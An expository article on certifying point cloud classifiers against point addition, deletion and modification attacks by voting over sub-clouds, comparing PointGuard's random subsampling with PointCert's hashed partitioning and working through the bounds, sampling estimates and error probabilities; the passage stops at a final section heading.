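# Certifying point cloud classifiers by voting: random subsampling and hashed partitioning

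## Attacks that add, delete or modify points, and what a certificate promises

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space on the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce these clouds, and self-driving cars, robotic grippers and augmented-reality headsets use them to recognise objects. A point cloud classifier takes one cloud and returns one label, such as "chair" or "car". Neural networks do this well on ordinary clouds but badly when an attacker has changed a few points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) and *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defend against such attacks by voting. Both classify many small subsets of the cloud and return the most common label, and both come with a theorem that gives the number of points an attacker can change without changing that label.

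Each point is a vector of three coordinates, sometimes with further values such as colour. The points have no order, so a network must return the same label whatever order a file lists them in. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network of the same name that passes each point separately through the same small network. It then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points, a step known as max pooling. The later network DGCNN computes features from each point and its neighbours together. Both networks correctly label about 90% of clouds on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories.

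Qi and colleagues proved that, because PointNet uses max pooling, its output depends only on a "critical" set of points no larger than the number of pooled features. They took this as a reason for robustness, since losing any other point leaves the output unchanged. An attacker can also use the critical set to choose which points to target.

### Four kinds of attack

In an addition attack, the attacker adds new points to the cloud, and in a deletion attack, the attacker removes existing ones. A modification attack changes the coordinates or other values of existing points but not their number. A perturbation attack can use any combination of these operations, though many attack papers use "perturbation" more narrowly to mean shifting existing points. Both defense papers let the attacker choose new positions freely. Zhang and colleagues point out that modifying a point amounts to deleting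 one point and adding another.

Moving one point is often enough to change the label a classifier gives a cloud. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) took ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points that the networks classified correctly. They used an attribution method to find the point that contributed most to the label, then moved only that point, by gradient steps, until the label changed. This worked on 98.7% of the clouds with PointNet and 90.9% with DGCNN. Max pooling explains much of PointNet's weakness to this attack. When they replaced it with an average over the points, the success rate fell to 44.8%, and with a median it fell to 0.9%. Accuracy on clean clouds also fell, from 87.1% to 83.8% with the average and 74.5% with the median.

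The attack is easy to spot because the moved point lands far from the object, where an outlier filter removes it. An attacker who wants to avoid notice must change more points, but still only a small share of the cloud. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, searched for groups of points whose small shifts reinforce one another. They fooled the networks on every ModelNet40 cloud they attacked, shifting about 34 of 1,024 points on PointNet and 62 on DGCNN.

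Deletion does less damage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, found that PointNet withstands the loss of nearly 200 of 1,024 points when they are removed at random, but not when an attacker chooses them. An attacker still has to delete many points, though. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, deleting the 200 points with the highest saliency scores (an estimate of how much each point matters to the label) fooled PointNet on about 60% of clouds and DGCNN on 46%.

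Defenses without a proof have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that achieved high success rates against a well-known outlier filter, and Zhang and colleagues cite one that always succeeded against defenses based on adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples. Researchers are therefore interested in certificates, which must hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

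### Counting the changed points

A certificate needs a measure of how much the attacker has changed. Write P for the original cloud, P′ for the attacked one and |P| for the number of points in P. Both defense papers define the perturbation size as

d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|,

the larger of the two point counts minus the number of points that the clouds share. Suppose P has 1,000 points, and the attacker moves two of them and adds one. The attacked cloud has 1,001 points and shares 998 with the original, so the perturbation size is 1,001 − 998 = 3.

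Equivalently, the perturbation size is the larger of two counts, the number of original points missing from P′ and the number of new points in P′. In the example, two points are missing and three are new, so the size is again 3. Moving a point adds one to each count, so it increases the size by one. Two deletions and one addition give a size of 2, because one deletion and the addition together count as one moved point.

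This measure does not depend on how far a point moves, so a certificate that covers a single modification also covers the one-point attack of Tan and Kotthaus. But an attacker who moves every point very slightly has modified all n points, and certificates for a few dozen points do not apply.

### Budgets and accuracies

The certified budget of a cloud is the largest perturbation size r for which the predicted label provably cannot change. The guarantee holds for every P′ with d(P, P′) ≤ r, however the attacker found it. The budget varies by cloud and by classifier. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it is wrong, so a classifier that labels every cloud a chair has an unlimited budget.

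For that reason, the papers report certified accuracy at r, the share of test clouds that are classified correctly and have a certified budget of at least r. For example, suppose a classifier labels four of five test clouds correctly, with certified budgets of 0, 12, 30 and 55. It mislabels the fifth, which has a budget of 80 but doesn't count at any r because its label is wrong. Certified accuracy is then 80% at r = 0, 40% at r = 30 and zero at r = 56.

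An undefended network has no certificate, so researchers measure its empirical accuracy by running one particular attack on the test clouds and counting the labels that are still correct. This is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, since a stronger attack could lower it. Certified accuracy at r is a lower bound on accuracy under attacks of that size, because every cloud counted towards it keeps its correct label under any such attack, and some of the others may keep theirs too.

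Empirical accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so only some comparisons between them are conclusive. With 30 modified points per ModelNet40 cloud, Liu and colleagues measured an empirical accuracy of 0% for plain PointNet and a certified accuracy of 69.7% for their vote. The vote is therefore more robust at this attack size, because its lower bound exceeds PointNet's upper bound. Under deletion attacks, they found that the undefended network's empirical accuracy can exceed the vote's certified accuracy, and they conclude that existing deletion attacks are too weak. That may be right, but the results are equally consistent with a network that tolerates deletions.

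### Why Gaussian noise certifies almost no points

Before these papers, the leading method for certifying large image classifiers was randomized smoothing, and it too takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of the input, classify many noisy copies and return the most frequent label. If the winning label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, the prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

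R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The theorem treats an input as a vector of fixed length. A cloud of n points with three coordinates each is a vector of 3n numbers, and the distance between two such clouds is well defined. Add or delete a point and the vector has a different length, so there is no distance to compare with R. Smoothing in this form can therefore certify modifications only.

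Even for modifications, comparing the radius R with a certified budget requires converting R to a number of points. If no two positions in the space are more than λ apart, an attacker who moves r points changes the vector by at most λ√r. The guarantee holds as long as this change stays within R, which gives a budget of R²/λ², rounded down. In ModelNet40 each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, so λ is the diagonal of a cube with side 2, or 2√3, and the divisor λ² is 12. For ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scans whose points have six values each, Liu and colleagues use a divisor of 15.

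Dividing by these numbers leaves a budget of almost zero. Liu and colleagues set σ to 0.5, at which smoothing is about as accurate on clean clouds as their own method, and they allow an error probability of 0.0001. Suppose all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the best possible outcome. R is then about 1.6, its square divided by 12 is about 0.2, and the budget rounds down to zero points. To certify a single point at this noise level, R would have to reach 3.46, which would take more than four trillion unanimous votes. More noise would also increase R, but σ would have to exceed 1.1 in a space only 2 wide, and that would destroy most of the object's shape.

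A better conversion would not help, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone guarantee nothing beyond the ball of radius R. A point anywhere in the cube is at least √3 (about 1.73) from the farthest corner, so moving a single point can always take the cloud outside a ball of radius 1.6. Smoothing's scores of zero in both defense papers therefore follow from arithmetic alone.

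They also don't measure how well smoothing serves its own purpose, which is to cover small shifts of many points at once. Work on distance certificates continues. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies robustness to changes of bounded Euclidean distance by a majority vote over subsets of points chosen by their spatial frequencies.

### The vote over sub-clouds, and two kinds of guarantee

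The voting defenses leave points in place and form many sub-clouds, each of which omits most of the cloud's points. An ordinary network such as PointNet, called the base classifier, labels each sub-cloud separately, and the most common label wins. If few sub-clouds contain a changed point, few votes can change, and the majority stands. Suppose 100 sub-clouds vote 80 to 20 for "chair" over "desk", a vote gap of 0.6. An attacker who reaches ten of them can at worst turn ten chair votes into desk votes, which leaves chair ahead by 70 to 30. This reasoning holds for any base classifier because it assumes that the attacker fully controls every vote a changed point can reach. It also holds when the attacker adds or deletes points, because sub-clouds can be formed from a cloud of any size.

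The remaining step is to count the votes the attacker can change, which the two methods do differently. Liu and colleagues use random subsampling, in which each sub-cloud consists of k points drawn uniformly from the cloud without replacement, so one point can appear in several sub-clouds. Zhang and colleagues use a hashed partition, where a hash function of a point's coordinates assigns it to one of m disjoint sub-clouds.

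The choice also determines the kind of guarantee. A certificate is wrong if some attacked cloud within the stated budget receives a different label. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the chance of this is at most α, the error probability. Random subsampling gives a probabilistic guarantee because there are far too many possible subsets to classify, so the vote shares have to be estimated from a sample. Gaussian smoothing is probabilistic for a similar reason. The randomness comes from the defender's own draws, so the limit holds for each cloud separately. At α = 0.0001, the expected number of wrong certificates over the 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40 is at most 0.25.

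With a deterministic guarantee, the certificate is always correct, although the label it certifies can still be wrong and its budget can still be zero. Hashed partitioning provides this guarantee because the base classifier labels every non-empty part and a fixed rule breaks ties. Zhang and colleagues regard probabilistic guarantees as insufficient for safety-critical systems that classify clouds continuously. The strength of this objection depends on how easily a defender can make α smaller.

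### Certifying the cloud that arrives

Benchmarks compute certificates on clean test clouds to measure how large an attack each prediction would survive. In use, the classifier receives only a cloud that an attacker may already have changed, so it can compute a budget only for that cloud.

This is enough because the perturbation size is symmetric, so exchanging P and P′ in the formula does not change its value. Suppose the received cloud gets the label "chair" with a certified budget of 12. If the attacker changed at most 12 points, the original cloud is within 12 changes of the received one, so the certificate guarantees that the classifier would have labeled the original "chair" too. However, the defender cannot check how many points the attacker changed. An attacker who replaces the entire cloud with a scan of a car gets the label "car", possibly with a large certified budget, and that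 certificate is still valid.

If the defender assumes that the attacker only added points, the deletion budget applies, because getting from the received cloud back to the original means deleting points. This matters under random subsampling, where the budgets for addition and deletion can differ.

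## Random subsampling: counting the subsets an attacker can touch

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for an ideal classifier that nobody could run. It passes every possible k-point subset of the cloud to the base classifier and returns the label that the most subsets receive. A cloud of n points has

C(n, k) = n! / (k! · (n − k)!)

such subsets. With 2,048 points and k = 16, the default in their experiments, that is about 4 × 10³⁹. The theorem leaves the estimation of the vote shares to a separate step and only has to count subsets.

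One network classifies all the subsets. Liu and colleagues train it on random k-point subsets of the training clouds, because a network trained on whole clouds labels 16-point clouds poorly. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the training affects only the size of the vote gap.

### Six points, taken two at a time

For example, a cloud of six points with k = 2 has C(6, 2) = 15 pairs. If the attacker moves one point, the ten pairs that don't contain it are unchanged, so the base classifier receives the same input and returns the same label for each. The other five pairs now contain the point in its new position, and the attacker may control all five of their votes.

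Suppose the original vote was 13 for "chair" and 2 for "desk". At worst, the five lost pairs had all voted chair and the five new ones all vote desk. Chair still wins, 8 to 7. If the original vote was 12 to 3, the same attack could make it 7 to 8. One modification can shift the difference between two labels by ten votes out of 15, so the vote gap has to exceed 10/15.

An attacker who deletes the point destroys the same five pairs but creates none, so the attacked cloud has only ten pairs. A vote of 11 to 4 becomes 6 to 4 at worst, and any gap above 5/15 is enough. Adding a seventh point keeps all 15 pairs and creates six more, one with each existing point. A vote of 11 to 4 then becomes 11 to 10 at worst, and the gap has to exceed 6/15.

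The attacker touches the same number of subsets whichever point they choose. Each point lies in five of the 15 pairs and, in general, in a fraction k/n of all subsets of size k. The critical points that decide PointNet's output on a whole cloud lie in no more subsets than any other point.

### Three groups of subsets

In the general case the original cloud P has n points, the attacked cloud P′ has t points, and the two share s points. The perturbation size is then r = max(n, t) − s. Every k-point subset of either cloud belongs to exactly one of three groups:

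- Original-only subsets contain at least one point that the attacker deleted or moved. There are C(n, k) − C(s, k) of them.
- Shared subsets consist entirely of points that both clouds contain. There are C(s, k) of them.
- Attacked-only subsets contain at least one new point. There are C(t, k) − C(s, k) of them.

For the single modification of the six-point cloud, these groups have 5, 10 and 5 members.

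The winning label receives a share p_A of the votes on P, and the runner-up receives p_B. The defender knows these shares but doesn't use which subsets cast which votes, and knows nothing about the labels of attacked-only subsets. The certificate must therefore cover the worst base classifier that could have produced the same shares. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies that classifier. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that this classifier gives the winning label to samples that are likely under the clean input but unlikely under the attacked one. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) turn this into a greedy procedure that sorts the possible samples by the ratio of the two probabilities and assigns the winning label from the top of the list until its share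 is used up.

Under random subsampling this ratio takes only three values. An original-only subset has probability 1/C(n, k) when the defender samples from P and zero when the defender samples from P′, so its ratio is infinite. A shared subset has probability 1/C(n, k) under one cloud and 1/C(t, k) under the other, which gives the ratio C(t, k)/C(n, k). An attacked-only subset has ratio zero. The worst classifier thus gives the winning label to every original-only subset and then to as many shared subsets as it needs to reach p_A. The attack destroys all the original-only votes, and the winner keeps at least

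p_A′ ≥ [p_A · C(n, k) − (C(n, k) − C(s, k))] / C(t, k).

The runner-up's best case is the reverse. All its votes come from shared subsets, where the attack cannot remove them, and it gains every attacked-only subset as well:

p_B′ ≤ [p_B · C(n, k) + (C(t, k) − C(s, k))] / C(t, k).

Any other label starts with no more votes than the runner-up and can gain no more, so this bound covers it too.

The label cannot change if the winner's lower bound exceeds the runner-up's upper bound. The common denominator C(t, k) cancels, and dividing by C(n, k) leaves

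p_A − p_B > 1 + C(t, k)/C(n, k) − 2 · C(s, k)/C(n, k).

The right-hand side is the number of subsets the attacker destroys plus the number the attacker creates, divided by the original number of subsets, C(n, k). The certified budget is the largest r for which the inequality holds at every cloud size t from n − r to n + r, with s = max(n, t) − r. Liu and colleagues find this budget by binary search.

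The exact shares are unknown in practice, so the theorem uses a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. True shares are whole multiples of 1/C(n, k), so the theorem rounds the lower bound up and the upper bound down to the next multiple. With 4 × 10³⁹ subsets, this rounding has no practical effect.

One of the proof's two close predecessors is *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), which classifies images after blanking out all but k random pixels. Its proof doesn't need the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Two images that differ in r pixels look identical in every sample that misses those pixels, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than the share of samples that include at least one of them. This argument covers only modification, because the images have a fixed number of pixels. When a point cloud grows or shrinks,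 the total number of votes also changes, which the bounds above must account for.

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) allows the size to change. Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of a training set and lets them vote, and the paper proves how many poisoned training examples the vote survives. The proof uses the same perturbation size and the same three groups. Because the samples are drawn with replacement, the share that contain a changed example is 1 − (1 − r/n)^k, and one can solve the inequality for r directly. PointGuard samples without replacement, so its inequality can't be solved this way, but it needs only one trained network, while bagging needs one for every sample.

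### Modification, addition and deletion

An attack that uses only one kind of operation fixes t and s, which simplifies the inequality. The last column below gives the smallest sufficient vote gap for 30 changed points in a cloud of 2,048, with k = 16.

| Attack | Size of attacked cloud | Shared points | The vote gap must exceed | For r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify r points | n | n − r | 2 · [1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k)] | 0.42 |
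| Add r points | n + r | n | C(n+r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 | 0.26 |
| Delete r points | n − r | n − r | 1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k) | 0.21 |

The expression 1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k) is the share of the original cloud's subsets that contain at least one of r given points, or the share of touched subsets for short. In the example, the share of untouched subsets is a product of 16 fractions,

(2018/2048) · (2017/2047) · … · (2003/2033) ≈ 0.789,

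because the first sampled point must avoid the 30 changed ones, then the second must, and so on. About 21% of subsets are therefore touched, although the attacker has changed only 1.5% of the points.

Certifying against deletion requires only a gap above this 21%. Deletion creates no new subsets, so the attacker can take votes from the winner but can't add any to the runner-up. Modification destroys the same subsets and creates an equal number of new ones, so for each subset destroyed, the winner can lose a vote and the runner-up can gain one. This doubles the required gap.

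Adding points takes no votes from the winner, so the threat comes only from the new subsets. Addition still requires a slightly larger gap than deletion, because the added points can combine with every original point and with one another. Adding thirty points creates 26% as many subsets as the original cloud had, while deleting thirty destroys 21%.

A perturbation attack can mix the operations, so the theorem has to check every t, but mixing never helps the attacker. In pure modification, t = n and s = n − r. If the attacked cloud is smaller than n, the number of shared points stays at n − r, so the attacker destroys as many subsets but creates fewer. If it is larger, each extra point comes with one more shared point, since r stays the same. This adds C(t, k−1) subsets to the attacked cloud and C(s, k−1) to the shared group, which the inequality counts twice. The required gap therefore falls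 as long as 2 · C(s, k−1) is larger than C(t, k−1).

That condition holds whenever a modification certificate exists. The vote gap cannot exceed 1, so such a certificate is possible only if the attacker touches fewer than half of all k-point subsets. The touched share is smaller for subsets of k − 1 points, and it shrinks further as the cloud grows. The certified budget against arbitrary perturbations therefore equals the budget against modification. At r = 30, for example, the required gap is 0.42 for 30 modifications, 0.35 for 15 modifications plus 15 additions, and 0.31 for 15 modifications plus 15 deletions.

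### From vote gaps to budgets

A gap of 0.42 is easier to reach when the losing votes are spread over many labels. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs more than 71% of them. If the losing votes are scattered over many of ModelNet40's 40 categories, the winner could pass with half the votes, provided no rival has more than about 7%.

Solving the three conditions for r gives the certified budget at each vote gap, again for 2,048 points and k = 16:

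| Vote gap | Modified points | Added points | Deleted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 33 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 60 | 113 |
| 0.9 | 74 | 83 | 273 |
| 1 | 86 | 90 | 2,032 |

The budgets for modification and addition are bounded even when the vote is unanimous. Modifying 87 points touches more than half of the subsets, so the runner-up could win using new subsets alone. Deletion has no such limit, because if every subset of the original cloud is labeled "chair", so is every subset of the remaining points, down to the last 16. A finite sample can never establish a gap of exactly 1, so no real certificate reaches the limit in the last row.

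A defender who assumes that the attacker only added points can use the deletion budget. At a gap of 0.6, the certificate then covers up to 113 added points, compared with 60 under the addition budget.

For small attacks, the share of touched subsets is close to k·r/n, the average number of changed points in a sub-cloud. In the example, this estimate is 0.23 and the exact share is 0.21. Halving k at a fixed vote gap therefore roughly doubles the number of modifications that can be certified. The 30 changed points touch 11% of subsets when k = 8 and 86% when k = 128, where no vote gap is large enough to certify 30 modifications. However, smaller sub-clouds are harder to classify, so the gap doesn't stay fixed as k falls.

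Jia and colleagues' formula for sampling with replacement gives a quick estimate of the modification budget. At a gap of 0.6, it gives 45 points, while the exact answer is 44. The estimate is slightly too high because a sample with repeated points contains fewer distinct points, so it is slightly less likely to include a changed one.

### Why the bound is tight

Liu and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger budget from the vote shares alone. For every r above the certified budget, they construct an attacked cloud and a base classifier. The classifier produces the same vote shares on the original cloud, but its votes on the attacked cloud favor a different label or tie.

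The classifier comes from the worst case in the derivation. It gives the winner's label to all original-only subsets and to just enough shared subsets to bring the total to p_A. It gives the runner-up's label to enough other shared subsets to make up p_B, and to every attacked-only subset. The remaining shared subsets go to the other labels. (The printed proof defines this remainder with an intersection sign where it needs a union.) The construction requires the bounds on the winner's and runner-up's shares to add up to at most 1, and the bounds for all labels to add up to at least 1.

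In the six-point cloud with a vote of 12 to 3, this classifier labels all five pairs that contain the targeted point "chair", along with seven of the other ten. It labels the remaining three pairs "desk", as well as any pair that contains the point's new position. After the attacker moves the point, the vote is therefore 7 to 8. A method that uses only the original counts of 12 and 3 cannot distinguish this classifier from a more robust one.

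Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, reach the same threshold for corrupted training data by a different method. They measure how far an attacker can shift the distribution of random samples by replacing some records. For sampling without replacement, they find that a certificate exists if and only if the gap exceeds twice the share of touched subsets, which is the modification condition above. Their result does not cover insertions or deletions. It also assumes that all records, including the replacements, are different. If some coincide, the certificate remains valid but may be smaller than necessary. Point clouds that are sets in the strict sense meet this condition, but a scan file that lists the same point twice does not.

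### What a certificate for any classifier gives up

A theorem that holds for any base classifier has to allow for the odd one constructed here. This classifier assigns the winning label to every subset that contains the attacker's chosen points, and the same rival label to every subset that contains even one new point.

Tan and Kotthaus changed PointNet's label on nearly every cloud by moving a single point, which gives the assumption about new points some support. But they chose each new position for one particular cloud. For the assumption to hold in the vote, one new position would have to work in every sub-cloud that contains the moved point, and with 2,048 points and k = 16 there are about 3 × 10³⁷ of these.

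The assumption about the winner's votes is also pessimistic. Suppose instead that the winner and the runner-up each have the same share of votes among the touched subsets as among the others. If a modification attack touches a share δ of the subsets, the winner's lead becomes (1 − δ) times the old gap, minus the δ that the runner-up gains. The old gap then only has to exceed δ/(1 − δ), which for 30 modified points is 0.27 instead of 0.42. A defender cannot rely on the lower figure, because an attacker would look for points whose subsets favour the winner, and ruling that out would mean checking every possible choice of 30 points.

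Lee and colleagues measured this kind of loss in a setting small enough for an exhaustive search. Their defense randomly changes pixel values in black-and-white images of handwritten digits and takes a vote, and its certificate also holds for any base classifier. When an attacker could change one pixel, the certified accuracy was 92.1%, and trying every possible attack gave a true accuracy of 95.4%. With two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. These results come from a different kind of randomness and from images, so they are weak evidence about the size of the loss for point clouds. But they show that a bound can be tight over all classifiers and still be far below the true accuracy of the classifier in use.

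Knowing more about the classifier can recover some of the loss. For decision trees that use each input feature at most once, Lee and colleagues compute the exact worst case by working through the tree branch by branch. On a dataset of molecules, the exact worst-case probability of a prediction differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average when the attacker changed a single feature. Networks such as PointNet have no such tree structure, and Liu and colleagues leave using knowledge about the point cloud classifier to future work.

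## Estimating the votes from sampled subsets, and the chance of a wrong certificate

Running the base classifier on all 4 × 10³⁹ sub-clouds of a 2,048-point cloud would take about 10²⁶ years, even at a million sub-clouds a second. Cohen and colleagues solve the same problem for Gaussian noise by sampling. Sampling is enough for random subsampling too, because the theorem requires only bounds on the vote shares.

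### The algorithm

Liu and colleagues compute the label and the certified budget together:

1. Draw N random sub-clouds of k points each. The draws are independent, so the same sub-cloud could in principle come up twice.
2. Label every sub-cloud with the base classifier and count the votes. The label with the most votes is the provisional winner.
3. Compute a lower bound on the winner's true share and an upper bound on the share of every other label.
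4. If the winner's lower bound is no higher than the runner-up's upper bound, abstain, which means returning neither a label nor a budget.
5. Otherwise, find the largest r that satisfies the theorem by binary search. For 2,048 points this takes about 11 trial values of r, and none of them requires another run of the base classifier.

Their default settings are N = 10,000 and α = 0.0001. ModelNet40 has c = 40 labels.

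### Bounds on forty shares at once

Because the draws are independent, the count for a label behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is the label's true share. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, turns this count into a lower bound on the true share. The bound is the smallest share that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one with probability above some small β.

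The calculation is simplest for a unanimous vote. If the winner's true share is p, then all N draws are votes for it with probability pᴺ. Setting this equal to β gives the lower bound β^(1/N) on p.

For other counts, the bounds are quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Write B(q; u, v) for its q-th quantile with parameters u and v. If the winner has N_A votes and another label has N_i, then

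lower bound on p_A = B(α/c; N_A, N − N_A + 1),

upper bound on p_i = B(1 − α/c; N_i + 1, N − N_i).

These formulas come from *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019). The PointGuard paper prints the upper bound with the parameters N_i and N − N_i + 1, apparently by mistake. Those parameters give the bound for N_i − 1 votes, and they leave it undefined for a label with no votes.

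The division by c is a Bonferroni correction. The certificate relies on 40 bounds, one for each label, and each fails with probability at most α/40. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, α, even though the counts depend on one another.

Jia and colleagues prove their guarantee for a label named in advance, whereas Liu and colleagues pick the winner from the same votes they use for the bounds. A strict proof along these lines would have to allow for a lower and an upper bound on every label, or 80 bounds, so their chances of error could add up to 2α. Dividing α by 80 instead of 40 would keep the total within α. In the 70-to-20 example below, with 10,000 draws, this would reduce the guaranteed gap by only about 0.001.

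Jia and colleagues rejected two standard methods for bounding many vote shares together. Goodman's method needs an expected count of at least five for each label, and many labels get almost no votes. Sison and Glaz's method reaches the stated confidence only approximately. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps exact intervals with the Bonferroni correction for a similar reason, since approximate intervals can overestimate a margin when shares are extreme or samples are small. For example, when a vote is unanimous, the usual normal approximation puts the sampling error at zero and the winner's share at exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish.

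A simpler option is to bound only the winner's share and assume that all the remaining votes go to one rival. This needs no correction for 40 labels, but it ignores information when the losing votes are spread across several labels. Jia and colleagues found that it gives better results for large certificates, where the winner has nearly all the votes, and worse results for small ones. Liu and colleagues use the separate bounds but cap the runner-up's share at one minus the winner's lower bound.

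### What 10,000 votes establish, and what 400 do

With α = 0.0001 and 40 labels, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.0001/40, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The table applies the formulas to two results, a unanimous vote and a 70% to 20% split with the other 10% scattered among the remaining labels. The last column gives the certified budget against modification for a cloud of 2,048 points with k = 16.

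| Sub-clouds drawn | Observed votes | Winner's share at least | Runner-up's share at most | Guaranteed gap | Modified points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | unanimous | 0.9987 | 0.0013 | 0.997 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 to 2,000 | 0.679 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 33 |
| 400 | unanimous | 0.968 | 0.032 | 0.94 | 78 |
| 400 | 280 to 80 | 0.588 | 0.302 | 0.29 | 19 |

If the defender knew that the shares were exactly 70% and 20%, the gap would be 0.50 and the budget 36 points. Estimating the shares from 10,000 draws lowers the budget by three points, and estimating them from 400 lowers it by 17. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample 25 times smaller has a margin about five times as wide. Increasing the sample to 100,000 draws raises the guaranteed gap only to about 0.49 and the budget to 35. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, too, certified accuracy hardly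 changes once N is large enough.

Separate bounds give a larger budget in the 70-to-20 case. With 10,000 draws, a defender who bounded only the winner's share and assigned the rest to one rival would get a gap of 0.37 and a budget of 25 instead of 33.

A unanimous vote from 10,000 draws certifies 86 modified points, the most that any vote can certify. Sampling lowers the certified number far more for deletion. The theoretical limit for a unanimous vote is 2,032 deleted points, but a guaranteed gap of 0.997 certifies only 634, and 400 unanimous votes certify about 320. The last few thousandths of the gap matter because the certified number of deletions rises steeply as the gap approaches 1.

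Abstention affects only close votes. If two labels share all 10,000 votes, the winner needs at least 5,229 of them to avoid abstention, a lead of 458. With 400 draws, it needs about 246 votes, or more than 61%. An abstention counts as an error in certified accuracy, even at r = 0. Zhang and colleagues attribute PointGuard's low accuracy on clean clouds at very small k to this kind of estimation. But with 10,000 draws, the bounds can cause an abstention on a clean cloud only if the lead is below about 460 votes, so estimation explains the low accuracy only if many clouds have votes that close.

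### What the error probability covers

For a given cloud, base classifier and k, the probability that the random draw of sub-clouds leads the algorithm to return a wrong certificate is at most α. A certificate is wrong if it does not hold for the ideal classifier, which counts the votes from every possible sub-cloud. Abstaining does not count as an error.

So α is not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the certificate is right, no attack within the budget changes the ideal classifier's label, however many the attacker tries. If it is wrong, at least one attack within the budget changes that label, but the attacker still has to find it. α does not apply to attacks beyond the budget.

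Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that confidence intervals give no guarantee for an individual estimate once it has been made. After the defender has drawn the sub-clouds, the certificate is either right or wrong, and α describes how often the procedure gives a wrong certificate over repeated draws.

The actual rate is usually well below α. Voráček explains that Clopper-Pearson bounds are conservative because a count can take only whole values. For example, if the winner's true share is above 0.9987, no sample of 10,000 can produce a lower bound that is too high. Small errors in the bounds also often don't change the certificate, because budgets are whole numbers and certifying one more point requires a gap about 0.012 larger.

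For the cloud with true shares of 70% and 20%, the certificate can be wrong only if it exceeds 36 points, which would require an observed gap of about 0.55 when the true gap is 0.50. A gap that large has a chance of less than one in ten million, which is under a thousandth of α.

The limit applies to one draw per cloud. A defender who dislikes a certificate cannot draw again and keep the better result because, as Voráček notes, the first test has already used up the allowed probability of failure. If the defender draws ten times and chooses freely among the results, the chance of a wrong certificate could be as high as 10α.

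Voráček solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one after each draw, that all hold simultaneously. The defender can therefore stop sampling as soon as the votes are decisive. In tests on small images with Gaussian noise, his method needed 531 draws on average to decide whether a prediction was robust at a radius of 0.5, while an earlier adaptive method needed 1,976. Voráček proposes it for any smoothing method that estimates vote shares by sampling, which would include random subsampling.

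### Thousands of clouds

The chance of at least one wrong certificate grows with the number of clouds. For the 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40 at α = 0.0001, adding up the individual limits gives an upper limit of 24.7% on this chance. If the defender samples subsets independently for each cloud, the limit falls to 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁶⁸, or 21.9%. A benchmark run may contain a wrong certificate, but it is very unlikely to contain many.

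The effect on reported accuracy is small. Jia and colleagues give a formula, taken from Cohen and colleagues, that converts a measured certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true one. Liu and colleagues measured 69.7% at 30 modified points, for which the formula gives a lower bound of 69.5% with 99.9% confidence.

Zhang and colleagues object to probabilistic guarantees because a system in constant use classifies many more clouds than a benchmark contains. They point out that an error probability of 0.001 means one wrong guarantee in every 1,000 classifications on average. (Strictly, one in 1,000 is the most that α allows, not the expected rate.) A system that classifies ten clouds a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it could issue up to 36 wrong certificates an hour at α = 0.001, and up to 3.6 at Liu and colleagues' default.

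The defender can address this by choosing a much smaller α. According to Voráček, the width of the bounds grows only with the square root of log(1/α)/N. Reducing α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² with 10,000 draws lowers the guaranteed gap in the 70-to-20 example from 0.46 to 0.43, and the budget from 33 points to 30. About 27,000 draws would restore the original gap. With α at 10⁻¹², a system processing ten clouds a second would issue, on average, at most one wrong certificate in about 3,000 years. The extra draws add running time because each one is another pass through the base classifier.

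Experiments support this answer. Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy curves for different confidence levels almost overlapped on two image datasets, and Liu and colleagues found little sensitivity to α on point clouds. Even at the default setting, wrong certificates are a minor problem compared with missing ones. On ModelNet40, 30.3% of clouds have a wrong label, no label or a budget below 30 points, which is about 3,000 times α. The objection is therefore weak as an argument about how often certificates fail.

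### The ideal classifier and the one that runs

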